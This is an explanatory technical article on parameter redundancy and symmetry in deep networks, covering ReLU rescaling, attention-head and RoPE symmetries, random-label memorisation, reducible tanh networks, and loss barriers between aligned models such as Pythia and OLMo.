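# Parameter redundancy in deep networks: what it means for interpretability, generalisation and compression

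## What does it mean for a network to have redundant parameters?

A neural network has redundant parameters when many of the adjustable numbers inside it can change, or be removed, with little or no effect on what the network does. Large trained networks have a great deal of this redundancy. Two of them can differ in every parameter and still give the same output for every input. Redundancy matters to anyone who wants to explain a network's inner workings, predict its behaviour on new data, or make it smaller.

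### Parameters, layers and training

*On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir, 2014) describes a neural network as a graph whose nodes are neurons and whose connections each carry a number, called a weight. A neuron multiplies each input by the weight on its connection, adds up the products, usually adds another number called the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the total. The neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the last outputs are scores, one per class.

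The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a popular activation function defined as relu(z) = max(0, z). It leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative totals into zero. A ReLU neuron with weight 3 and no bias turns the input 2 into relu(6) = 6, and the input −2 into relu(−6) = 0. A neuron "fires" on an input when its output is above zero.

The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. An engineer chooses the architecture (how many layers, how many neurons in each, which activation function), and training sets the parameters. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples; the average squared error is a common choice. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, repeating this many thousands of times. Its usual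 form, stochastic gradient descent, estimates the direction from a few examples at a time. A network generalises when it performs well on data that was not used in training.

This procedure doesn't tie the number of parameters to the number of examples. A layer of 500 neurons that takes its input from another 500 has 250,000 weights, whether the training set holds ten images or ten million. A network with more parameters than it needs to fit its training data is overparameterised, and the data then don't determine a unique set of parameter values. The smallest case has two weights and one example. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 1) with correct output 4. Every pair of weights that sums to 4 has zero loss, and these pairs form an infinite line that includes (4, 0), (1, 3) and (−96, 100). On the new input (1, 0), those three pairs give outputs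 of 4, 1 and −96.

### Three grades of equivalence

So "different parameters, same network" is ambiguous. Two parameter settings can match in three senses:

1. They give the same output on every possible input.
2. They give the same output, or nearly the same, on the data that matter.
3. They get the same score, but with different outputs.

The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) similarly distinguishes between parameter changes that preserve the output on all inputs, those that preserve it on a given batch of data, and those that preserve only the loss.

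A single ReLU neuron illustrates grade 1. Suppose it has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, so that it contributes 2·relu(3x) to the next layer. Changing the incoming weight to 1 and the outgoing weight to 6 gives 6·relu(x), which is the same function because relu(ax) = a·relu(x) for any positive a. Both versions give 12 at x = 2 and 0 for any negative x. Any positive incoming weight gives the same function, as long as the product of the two weights stays at 6. A change of this kind is a parameter symmetry, and no experiment on inputs and outputs can detect it.

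For an example of grade 2, take a neuron that computes relu(x − 10), where x is a pixel value between 0 and 1. The neuron outputs 0 on every real image, so changing its outgoing weight from 5 to −300 has no effect on any of them. But the change does alter the function the network computes, because at x = 12 the neuron outputs 2 and its contribution goes from 10 to −600. (A neuron that computes relu(0·x − 1) outputs 0 on every possible input, so its outgoing weight is redundant in the strict sense of grade 1.) Grade 2 redundancy is always relative to a dataset, since a neuron that never fires on one dataset may fire on another.

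Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, provide a way to measure "nearly" in grade 2. They consider exact symmetry too narrow a notion for understanding performance, since a change to the parameters can have a tiny but nonzero effect. Their measure is half the mean squared difference between the two networks' outputs on a probe set, which is a fixed, finite sample of inputs. For example, if there are two probe inputs and the outputs differ by 0.1 on one and 0.3 on the other, the result is (0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.025. A value of zero means that the outputs match exactly on the probe set, but they may still differ on other inputs.

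Grade 3 is much weaker, because networks with the same accuracy or loss can give different outputs. Suppose two classifiers each get 95% of 1,000 test images right, so each makes 50 errors. If they give the same wrong answers on the same 50 images, they agree on the whole test. If their errors don't overlap, they disagree on 100 images, a tenth of the test. For loss, Zhao and colleagues give the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on the dot products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. They show that rotating all the outputs together changes the outputs but not the loss.

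Two networks that give the same output on every input also give the same outputs on any chosen dataset, and so get the same score on it. But networks with the same score can give different outputs, and networks that match on one dataset can differ on other inputs. Experiments mostly report scores, which alone don't show that the outputs match.

### Predicting most of a network from a small part of it

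*Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning* (Denil, Shakibi and colleagues, 2013) was an early demonstration of how much redundancy trained networks contain. It starts from the familiar observation that, in networks trained on natural images, the incoming weights of a first-layer neuron form a smooth picture when laid out one per pixel, with an edge or a stripe in it. The weight at one pixel is therefore usually close to an average of its neighbours, so storing it separately is wasteful.

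Denil and colleagues applied this during training. For each neuron, they picked a random subset of pixel positions and trained only the weights there. A regression formula predicted the rest, weighting nearby positions more heavily according to exp(−distance²/2σ²). For three pixels in a row, with σ = 1 and no extra smoothing, outer weights of 0.8 and 0.6 give a predicted middle weight of 0.534 × (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 0.75. Deeper layers have no pixel grid, so for the fully connected networks they first trained each layer to reconstruct its own input, then used the correlations between neurons in place of distance.

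They tried this on handwritten digits, speech and small colour photographs. The digit network had 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 500 neurons and 10 outputs. For the photographs, from the CIFAR-10 dataset, they used a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image. Learning only 25% of its parameters had a negligible effect on accuracy. In the best case, they predicted more than 95% of a network's weights with no drop in accuracy.

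The predicted weights behind that figure were still in the network. The layer kept all its neurons, and the regression formula supplied the weights that training no longer had to find. The choice of formula also mattered. When Denil and colleagues let training find both the small set of free weights and the rule for expanding them, performance tended to fall. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) accepts the result as support for substantial redundancy in trained weights, but notes that the predictors depend on the task and that the work offers no guarantee over a whole class of functions. The comparison was of accuracy, so it establishes a grade 3 match but doesn't show whether the networks with predicted weights made the same mistakes as the full ones.

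### Fitting random labels

Three years later, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) studied this surplus by testing what a network's parameters can fit. They took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so a picture of a frog might be labelled a truck. A network could now fit the labels only by memorising them. They then trained standard networks on this data without changing the training settings.

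The networks fitted the list. The table gives the results without data augmentation or weight decay, two common regularisers (techniques meant to keep a network from memorising). "Inception" and "AlexNet" are scaled-down versions of well-known image classifiers, and the other two are plain fully connected networks.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
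|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Test accuracy after training on random labels is at chance, as it must be. More surprisingly, the fourth column shows that the small Inception network, with about 33 parameters for each training image, memorised all 50,000 random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. On ImageNet, with nearly 1.3 million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks again fitted the training set perfectly, and the test error rose steadily with the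 fraction corrupted.

To support the experiment, they proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on any n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The proof uses d weights to reduce each input to a single number, then sorts the inputs by that number. Each input gets a neuron whose threshold lies below its number and above the previous input's. The first input activates only the first neuron, the second activates the first two, and so on, so the outgoing weights can be set one at a time. For example, suppose the two inputs reduce to 1 and 2, the thresholds are 0 and 1.5, and the desired outputs are 3 and −1. The first outgoing weight must be 3. At the second input, the first neuron contributes 6 and the second neuron outputs 0.5, so the second outgoing weight must be −14 to give 6 − 7 = −1.

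For the cropped CIFAR-10 images, d is 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352. By the theorem, some two-layer network with 122,352 weights labels all 50,000 training images correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly. Nobody would expect training to find this network, but its training accuracy matches that of the best possible classifier.

This is why the experiment bothered theorists. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test performance when the class of functions a method can produce is limited. In the experiment, gradient descent easily reached settings that memorised random labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this undercuts the argument that gradient descent reaches only a limited class of the functions the architecture allows.

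### Redundant after training, useful during it

Parameters that are redundant after training may still have been useful during it, because a small network can be very hard to train to compute even a function it can represent.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, tested this in a setting where the right size is known. A "teacher" network with k ReLU neurons generates the answers, and gradient descent trains a "student" with n neurons to reproduce them. With n = k, the student has exactly enough neurons for a perfect copy. They ran 1,000 random starts for every combination of sizes up to 20. When the teacher had six or more neurons, students of the same size often got stuck in a local minimum, a parameter setting from which every small step raises the loss although a better setting exists elsewhere. The risk grew with size. One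 spare neuron made this much rarer, and with two or more they found no stuck runs. *Student Specialization in Deep ReLU Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (2019) similarly reports that a student of the teacher's size gets stuck despite long training, while larger students recover more of the teacher's neurons.

These are toy problems, and successes with up to 20 neurons don't prove the same for larger ones. But there is a simple reason to expect it for very large networks. Livni and colleagues consider a network whose last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. Even with random weights in all the earlier layers, the examples will generally produce linearly independent patterns in that layer. Finding output weights that fit the data is then an easy problem with no bad local minima. Livni and colleagues add that networks this large would overfit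 in any reasonable scenario, so the argument only explains why they are easy to fit to the training data.

Denil's result is compatible with this. Those networks kept all their neurons and lost only the freedom to set each weight separately, whereas the extra capacity that kept Safran and Shamir's student networks from failing came from whole neurons.

### What redundancy puts in question

Even when a network has room to memorise noise, training on real data often finds parameter settings that work on new data. Redundancy may favour such settings, or it may merely not prevent them. Researchers disagree on how strange this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reproduces the random-label behaviour with much simpler models and argues that decades-old theory accounts for it. But Sterkenburg and colleagues see a gap in explanations that appeal to the simplicity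 of the trained network, because they know of no theorem that links a single model's simplicity to its performance on new data.

Redundancy poses a different problem for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by tracing the neurons and weights that produce it. If other parameters would have produced the same behaviour, it is unclear how much of such an explanation is about the behaviour and how much is about the particular parameters that training happened to reach. It is also unclear whether two incompatible explanations of one network could both pass every test.

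Redundancy also suggests that networks can be compressed, since weights that can be predicted from other weights may not need to be stored. Engineers do shrink networks by removing parameters or keeping fewer digits of each, and they often call the result lossless when accuracy holds. But equally accurate networks can behave differently, and the 95% classifiers above could disagree on a tenth of their images. This raises two questions about compression, which are how small a network can become before its behaviour changes and whether the usual tests would detect the change.

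## Which changes to the weights leave the function exactly the same?

In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) define a parameter symmetry as a map φ from parameter settings to parameter settings such that f_θ(x) = f_φ(θ)(x) for every input x and every setting θ. Here θ is all the parameters together, and f_θ is the function the network computes with them.

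A symmetry must leave the function unchanged at every setting of the weights. Changing the outgoing weight of a neuron that never fires doesn't qualify, because the same change would alter the function of most other networks of that shape. Some exact redundancy therefore comes from symmetries, which follow from the architecture, so an engineer can list them before training starts. The rest depends on the particular weights and is much harder to find.

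### Reordering, rescaling and flipping neurons

Reordering the hidden neurons of a network leaves its function unchanged if each neuron keeps its incoming and outgoing weights. In a two-layer network f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), each row of W₁ holds one neuron's incoming weights, each column of W₂ holds one neuron's outgoing weights, and σ applies the activation function to each neuron separately. Reordering the neurons with a permutation matrix P replaces W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ. Because σ applies the same function to every neuron, σ(Pz) = Pσ(z). The new network therefore computes W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x), which equals f(x) because PᵀP is the identity. For example, swapping the two neurons in 2·relu(3x) + 5·relu(−x) gives 5·relu(−x) + 2·relu(3x), which is the same function.

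The argument works for any pair of invertible matrices A and B with σ(Az) = Bσ(z). Replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂B⁻¹ then leaves the function alone. Which pairs exist depends on the activation function:

- For ReLU, A and B can be the same diagonal matrix of positive numbers. This is the rescaling of a single neuron from the previous section. If the neuron has a bias, the bias scales too, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) spells out: 2·relu(3x + 1) equals 1·relu(6x + 2). The neuron's own activation doubles, even though the output stays the same.
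- For tanh, an S-shaped function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the diagonal entries can be 1 or −1. Flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights has no effect: 4·tanh(3x − 2) equals −4·tanh(−3x + 2). Rescaling fails, because doubling the input to tanh doesn't double its output.

Reordering neurons or flipping their signs moves the weights to a separate point in parameter space. A tanh layer with three neurons has 3! = 6 orders and 2³ = 8 choices of sign, so most settings are one of 48 isolated points that give the same function. ReLU rescaling is continuous, so each ReLU neuron adds one free direction, along which the weights can change without affecting the function. Only these free directions reduce the number of parameters needed to describe a function.

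Lim and colleagues also built networks that lack these symmetries. In one design, they froze a different subset of each neuron's incoming weights at random constants. Swapping two neurons would require moving their frozen weights, which the design doesn't allow. They proved that this removes the permutation symmetries, and they believe, but have not proved, that it also removes the rescaling symmetries.

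### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have more free directions than this. A transformer keeps a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), called the residual stream, and each layer adds its output to that vector. An attention head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, and a fourth matrix, W_O, maps the average back into the residual stream. The layer adds up the results of all its heads, so reordering the heads doesn't change the function.

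If the token vectors are rows, the score between tokens m and n is proportional to x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, so it depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, use this to derive a large family of symmetries. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ inserts M M⁻¹ into the middle of the product, where it cancels. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have dot product 5. If M has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the query becomes (1, 3) and the key becomes (2, 1), and the dot product is still 2 + 3 = 5.

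The value and output matrices allow the same change, with W_V M and M⁻¹W_O. In both the query-key and value-output pairs, M can be any invertible matrix because no nonlinear function sits between the two matrices. A ReLU neuron has one between its incoming and outgoing weights, so it permits only rescaling. M has d² free entries, where d is the head dimension (the length of the query vector), so a head of dimension 64 has 4,096 free directions in its query-key pair and another 4,096 in its value-output pair.

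### What rotary position encoding forbids

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which many recent models use to represent word order, removes most of the query-key freedom. It groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. R now sits between M and M⁻¹, so they cancel only if M commutes with R (MR = RM) at every distance.

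For example, suppose M doubles the first coordinate of the query and halves the first coordinate of the key. The query (1, 0) becomes (2, 0), and the key (0, 1) stays the same. If R then rotates the key by 90 degrees to (1, 0), M changes the score from 1 to 2.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that under RoPE, M can still rotate and rescale each coordinate pair separately, but can't mix pairs or stretch only one axis of a pair. This leaves two free numbers per pair, so the total equals the head dimension. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) derives the same count, on the condition that no two pairs rotate at the same speed. A head of dimension 64 therefore keeps only 64 of the 4,096 query-key directions that would leave the function unchanged without RoPE. RoPE doesn't restrict changes to the value and output weights.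 But in grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values, *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that the heads in a group must also share one value-output change.

With fewer symmetries, the same number of parameters can represent a larger class of functions. Tran and colleagues offer this as a theoretical reason for RoPE's popularity, but the size of the gain, counted below, makes that doubtful.

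### Rotating the residual stream

Another continuous symmetry involves the whole network at once. RMSNorm, a common normalisation step, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries before a layer uses it. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so rotating it before normalising gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. For example, the vector (3, 4) and its quarter-turn (−4, 3) both have a root mean square of about 3.54.

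Li and Shen use this to rotate the residual stream. They multiply every matrix that adds to the stream by a rotation G, and every matrix that takes input from it by the inverse rotation, so each layer receives the same input as before. An arbitrary invertible matrix would not work, because it would change lengths. All the layers must share one rotation, because each adds its output to the same stream. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) gives each layer its own rotation, but only by adding an extra rotation to each skip connection, which changes the architecture.

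In practice, normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned gain, which would break the symmetry. Li and Shen restore it by folding the gains into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, which confines the vector to the directions perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), so the rotation has one fewer dimension to act in.

### The count for GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has about 124 million parameters. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers, with head dimension 64 and a residual stream of 768 numbers. It adds position vectors to the token vectors at the start instead of using RoPE, so its heads keep the full query-key freedom. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free angles.

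| Symmetry | Calculation | Free directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key changes | 144 × 64² | 589,824 |
| Value-output changes | 144 × 64² | 589,824 |
| Rotation of the residual stream | 768 × 767 / 2 | 294,528 |
| Reordering heads and neurons | discrete | 0 |
| Total | | 1,474,176 |

The total is about 1.2% of the parameters. The rotation figure is slightly too high because GPT-2's use of LayerNorm reduces it to 293,761. GPT-2 also uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score the next token, so the gain of the final normalisation layer has no separate matrix to fold into. The rotation is therefore exact only after an engineer gives embedding and scoring separate copies of the matrix. Smaller freedoms in the biases and normalisation layers add less than a tenth of a percentage point. The neurons outside the attention heads use a smooth relative of ReLU that doesn't allow rescaling, so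 they can be reordered but add no free directions.

A model of the same shape with RoPE would have 144 × (4,096 + 64) + 294,528 = 893,568 free directions, or 0.7%. The gain Tran and colleagues point to would therefore be half a percent of this model's parameters.

Generic symmetries account for an even smaller share of the parameters in ordinary networks. Denil and colleagues' digit network, with two hidden layers of 500 neurons, has 648,010 weights and biases. With ReLU neurons it would have 1,000 rescaling directions, or 0.15% of the number of parameters. Yet in their best case they could predict more than 95% of a network's weights, so generic symmetries are far too few to explain compression on that scale.

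Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, prove a tighter bound on the covering number of a class of networks, which is the number of functions needed so that every function in the class lies within a distance ε of one of them. For S parameters of bounded size, the standard bound grows like (1/ε)^S. Accounting for rescaling lowers the exponent to S − H, where H is the number of neurons that can be rescaled independently, and accounting for reordering divides the bound by the number of possible orders.

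Reordering and rescaling remove only a small part of the bound's exponent. A network with 784 inputs, a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and one output has 100,609 parameters, so at ε = 0.01, (1/ε)^S is about 10²⁰¹²¹⁸. Reordering divides the bound by 128! ≈ 3.86 × 10²¹⁵, and rescaling divides it by another 10²⁵⁶. Together the two symmetries remove 471 of the 201,218 powers of ten, or 0.2%.

Deng and colleagues also prove that the exponent S − H can't be lowered. So when the weights may take any values in their range, nearly every parameter affects the function. If a trained network can shrink by much more than about 1%, it must be because of the particular weights that training reached, or because small changes to the output are allowed.

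### Networks with neurons to spare

The clearest case of exact redundancy in particular weights is a network that could do its job with fewer neurons. Farrugia-Roberts, in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), studies this for tanh networks with one hidden layer. Such a network is reducible if at least one of four conditions holds:

1. A neuron has zero outgoing weight, so it contributes nothing.
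2. A neuron has zero incoming weight, so its output is constant and the output bias can replace it.
3. Two neurons have the same incoming weight and bias, so one can take over the other's outgoing weight.
4. Two neurons have opposite incoming weights and biases, so they merge in the same way after a sign flip.

Two neurons of the third kind cancel if their outgoing weights sum to zero. Otherwise they merge into one. Sussmann proved in 1992 that if none of these conditions holds, no smaller network of this type computes the same function.

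Spare neurons turn isolated solutions into continuous families of solutions. Suppose the target function is 5·tanh(2x). A single tanh neuron computes it with only two settings: an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, or both weights negated. No path of equivalent settings joins these two. With two neurons, both incoming weights can be 2 and the outgoing weights can be any pair that sums to 5, as in 3·tanh(2x) + 2·tanh(2x), so the solutions include a whole line.

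The spare neuron also lets us move a working neuron to another position without changing the function along the way. Suppose the first neuron has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 5, and the second has all its weights at zero. Raising the second neuron's incoming weight to 2 has no effect, because its outgoing weight is zero. The two neurons now have the same incoming weight, so the outgoing weights can move from (5, 0) to (0, 5) with a constant sum. Finally, the first neuron's incoming weight can fall to 0. Each of the three steps is a straight line through equivalent settings. Two working neurons can swap places by using a spare one as temporary storage, much as a programmer swaps two variables, and a similar sequence of steps flips a neuron's sign.

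Copies that were isolated in the smallest network are therefore connected in a wider one. According to Zhao and colleagues, Şimşek and colleagues (2021) proved that one extra neuron per layer is enough to join the reordered copies of a minimal network into a single connected set. Farrugia-Roberts proves that, for any reducible network in his class, a path made of straight segments connects any two equivalent settings. If half the neurons or fewer could compute the same function, seven segments are enough, however large the network is. The number stays small because the spare neurons can store all the working ones at once, so the moves happen in parallel.

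Two separately trained networks almost never compute exactly the same function, so the theorem rarely connects them. Exact reducibility is also rare in one sense, because with probability 1, randomly drawn weights satisfy none of the four conditions. Farrugia-Roberts replies that training doesn't draw weights at random and may favour simple, reducible solutions. Trained networks could also be close to reducible without being exactly so, but he notes that detecting this precisely is computationally intractable.

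### Is the list of symmetries complete?

In tanh networks, reordering units and flipping signs are largely the only changes that leave the function the same. Sussmann showed this for irreducible networks with one hidden layer, and later work extended it to deeper networks under certain conditions. For attention, Tran and colleagues restate a similar earlier result that, for almost all weights, two attention layers compute the same function only if head reordering and the invertible changes described above turn one into the other. They also extend it to RoPE, which allows a smaller set of changes. Both attention theorems cover a single layer, not a whole transformer, and *Transformer models are gauge invariant* leaves open whether its list of changes is complete.

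This question is harder to answer for ReLU networks because their neurons can switch off completely. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick use "hidden symmetry" for any equivalence beyond reordering and rescaling, and describe several ways one can arise (*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, 2023).

The simplest hidden symmetry comes from a neuron that can never fire. If u and v are outputs of earlier ReLU neurons, they are never negative, so a neuron that computes relu(−2u − 3v − 1) always outputs zero, and small changes to that neuron's weights and bias leave its output at zero. Another hidden symmetry arises when two neurons in consecutive layers are never active together. Suppose the first layer computes a = relu(x) and c = relu(−x), and a neuron in the second layer computes relu(c − 1 + w·a). When x is negative, a is zero and w has no effect. When x is positive, c is zero and the neuron's input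 is −1 + wx, which is negative for any w below zero, so the neuron outputs zero. The function is therefore the same for w = −1 and w = −50. ReLU networks with hidden symmetries occupy a nonzero volume of parameter space, unlike reducible tanh networks, so a network with random weights can have them.

Grigsby and colleagues prove that if every layer is at least as wide as the input, some region of weight space with nonzero volume contains no hidden symmetries. Earlier work had proved the same for networks whose layers never get wider. To find out how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues estimated the functional dimension of randomly initialised networks, which is the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. The results suggest that the chance of having no hidden symmetries falls towards 0 as networks get deeper, and rises towards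 1 as the width and the input dimension grow together. Large modern networks are both deep and wide, so the two trends have opposite effects on them, and the experiments don't cover weights after training.

Deng and colleagues prove that reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries of ReLU networks that apply to the whole parameter space and vary smoothly across it. The precise condition, quasianalyticity, requires that a symmetry's behaviour near any one point determines it everywhere. The theorem doesn't rule out changes that work only because two neurons are never active together, since those changes would alter the function in networks where the neurons are active together. For networks with one hidden layer, they show that almost all non-degenerate settings also have no hidden equivalents. Whether the same holds for deeper ReLU networks is an open problem.

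## Are separately trained networks the same solution in different coordinates?

Two networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data from different random initialisations, usually reach similar scores with completely different weights. But symmetries give every network a huge number of copies that compute the same function, so the second network could be close to one of the first network's copies. Most of the difference between their weights would then come from labelling, such as which neuron comes first or which way the axes of the residual stream point.

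The usual test is to average the weights. If the networks are nearly the same after relabelling, the averaged network should work about as well as they do.

### The loss barrier

Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of the two networks and L the loss. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the mixture λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B moves along the straight line from B to A. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the same mixture of the two end losses:

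B(θ_A, θ_B) = max over λ of { L(λθ_A + (1−λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1−λ)L(θ_B)] }

For example, if the end losses are 0.2 and 0.4 and the excess is greatest at the midpoint, where the loss is 0.9, the barrier is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Some papers subtract the average of the end losses even when the peak is not at the midpoint, which makes little difference if the end losses are similar. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) call two networks linearly mode connected when their losses are similar and the barrier between them is about zero. A "mode" is a trained solution.

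Two copies of the same network can have a loss barrier between them. Take two ReLU neurons that together compute relu(x) − relu(−x) = x. Their incoming weights are (1, −1) and their outgoing weights are also (1, −1). Swapping the neurons gives a copy in which both pairs of weights are (−1, 1). Averaging the two copies sets all four weights to zero, so the output is 0 for every input. If the task is to reproduce the inputs 1 and −1, and the loss is mean squared error, each copy has a loss of 0 and their average has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. At a fraction λ of the way along the straight line from one copy to the other, the output is (2λ−1)²x, which is x/4 when λ = 1/4.

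Swapping the neurons back removes this barrier. A barrier between two networks is therefore weak evidence that they solve the task differently, unless someone has first searched for an ordering of the neurons that lowers it.

### Curved paths, permutations and Git Re-Basin

In 2018, Garipov et al. and Draxler et al. found that curved or bent paths of nearly constant loss can join separately trained networks. According to Theus et al., this supported the view that the solutions found by training lie in one connected region. It did not explain why the straight line between two such networks usually crosses a high loss barrier.

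Entezari and colleagues (2022) conjectured that the barrier between separately trained networks arises because their neurons are in different orders. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) restates the conjecture as the claim that, for any two sufficiently wide trained networks, there is, with high probability, a reordering of the second network's neurons that makes the barrier small. The conjecture doesn't provide a way to find that reordering, and a single layer of 512 neurons has more than 10¹¹⁶⁶ possible orders.

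*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2023) made the search practical. Its weight-matching method needs no data and works as follows:

1. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of all the other layers fixed.
2. Score every pairing of a neuron from network A with a neuron from network B. The score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights, so neurons with similar connections score highly.
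3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score. This is a standard assignment problem that a computer can solve quickly.
4. Reorder B's neurons to match, then move to another layer. Repeat until the orders stop changing.

In the two-neuron example, A's first neuron scores 1·(−1) + 1·(−1) = −2 with the copy's first neuron and 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 with its second, so the method swaps them. In deep networks, the best order for each layer's neurons depends on the order in neighbouring layers. Finding the best combination is NP-hard, so the method can return a decent one rather than the best.

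Weight matching brought the barrier to about zero for some image classifiers, but only very wide ones. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues needed 32 times the normal width for ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, and 4 times for VGG-16, an older and larger design. Since the number of weights grows roughly with the square of the width, the wide ResNet-20 has about a thousand times as many weights as the ordinary one. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) reports that at both normal and double width, ResNet-20 pairs still have large barriers after alignment.

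### Aligning transformers

Reordering is too limited for transformers, which also have continuous symmetries in the attention heads and the residual stream. Theus and colleagues therefore extended weight matching to find a rotation of the residual stream, then refined the result with a procedure called learned matching. At each step, they mix the two networks with a random λ between 0.4 and 0.6, compute the mixture's loss on some training data, and adjust the transformations by gradient descent to lower it. Because the transformations are symmetries, they don't change the function that either network computes.

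The tests used small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and two small GPT-2-style language models. The table gives the loss barriers. Activation matching pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
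| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching, with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

For the vision models, adding the rotation removed what remained of the barrier. For language models, the barrier is easier to interpret in terms of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and is lower for a better model. A barrier of 0.41 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, while the unaligned barrier of 4.35 multiplies it by about 77.

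Learned matching depended heavily on its starting point. When it started from weight matching, the vision models reached a zero barrier within one or two passes over the data. Without that start, they still had a barrier after 15 passes.

Li and Shen applied a similar method to much larger public models. They learned the invertible changes inside each attention head as well as the rotation, and they transformed both networks instead of one. They prove that transforming one network can achieve the same result as transforming both, yet transforming both lowered the barrier between two 160-million-parameter language models from 0.27 to 0.18. The extra parameters seem to make the search easier, much as spare neurons helped Safran and Shamir's student networks.

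The language-model results below are for pairs of Pythia models, a family from the research group EleutherAI, and for two other pairs. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Perplexity is measured on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles.

| Pair | Barrier before | Barrier after | Perplexity at the ends | Lowest on the path | Highest on the path |
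|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 | 71.27, 64.67 | 45.44 | 82.47 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.99 | 0.37 | 22.31, 24.46 | 16.72 | 33.76 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 | 17.69, 17.64 | 12.99 | 22.25 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 | 13.22, 12.98 | 9.72 | 15.71 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 | 15.71, 15.01 | 11.73 | 26.72 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 | 10.83, 11.61 | 9.84 | 51.80 |

These are very large reductions. Li and Shen describe the 160M result as near-zero, which is generous, since a barrier of 0.18 means about 20% more perplexity. They also describe the barriers of billion-parameter models as small, but OLMo-7B's perplexity more than quadruples along the path. They acknowledge that OLMo is an exception and suggest that training data, initialisation and the course of training matter as well as size.

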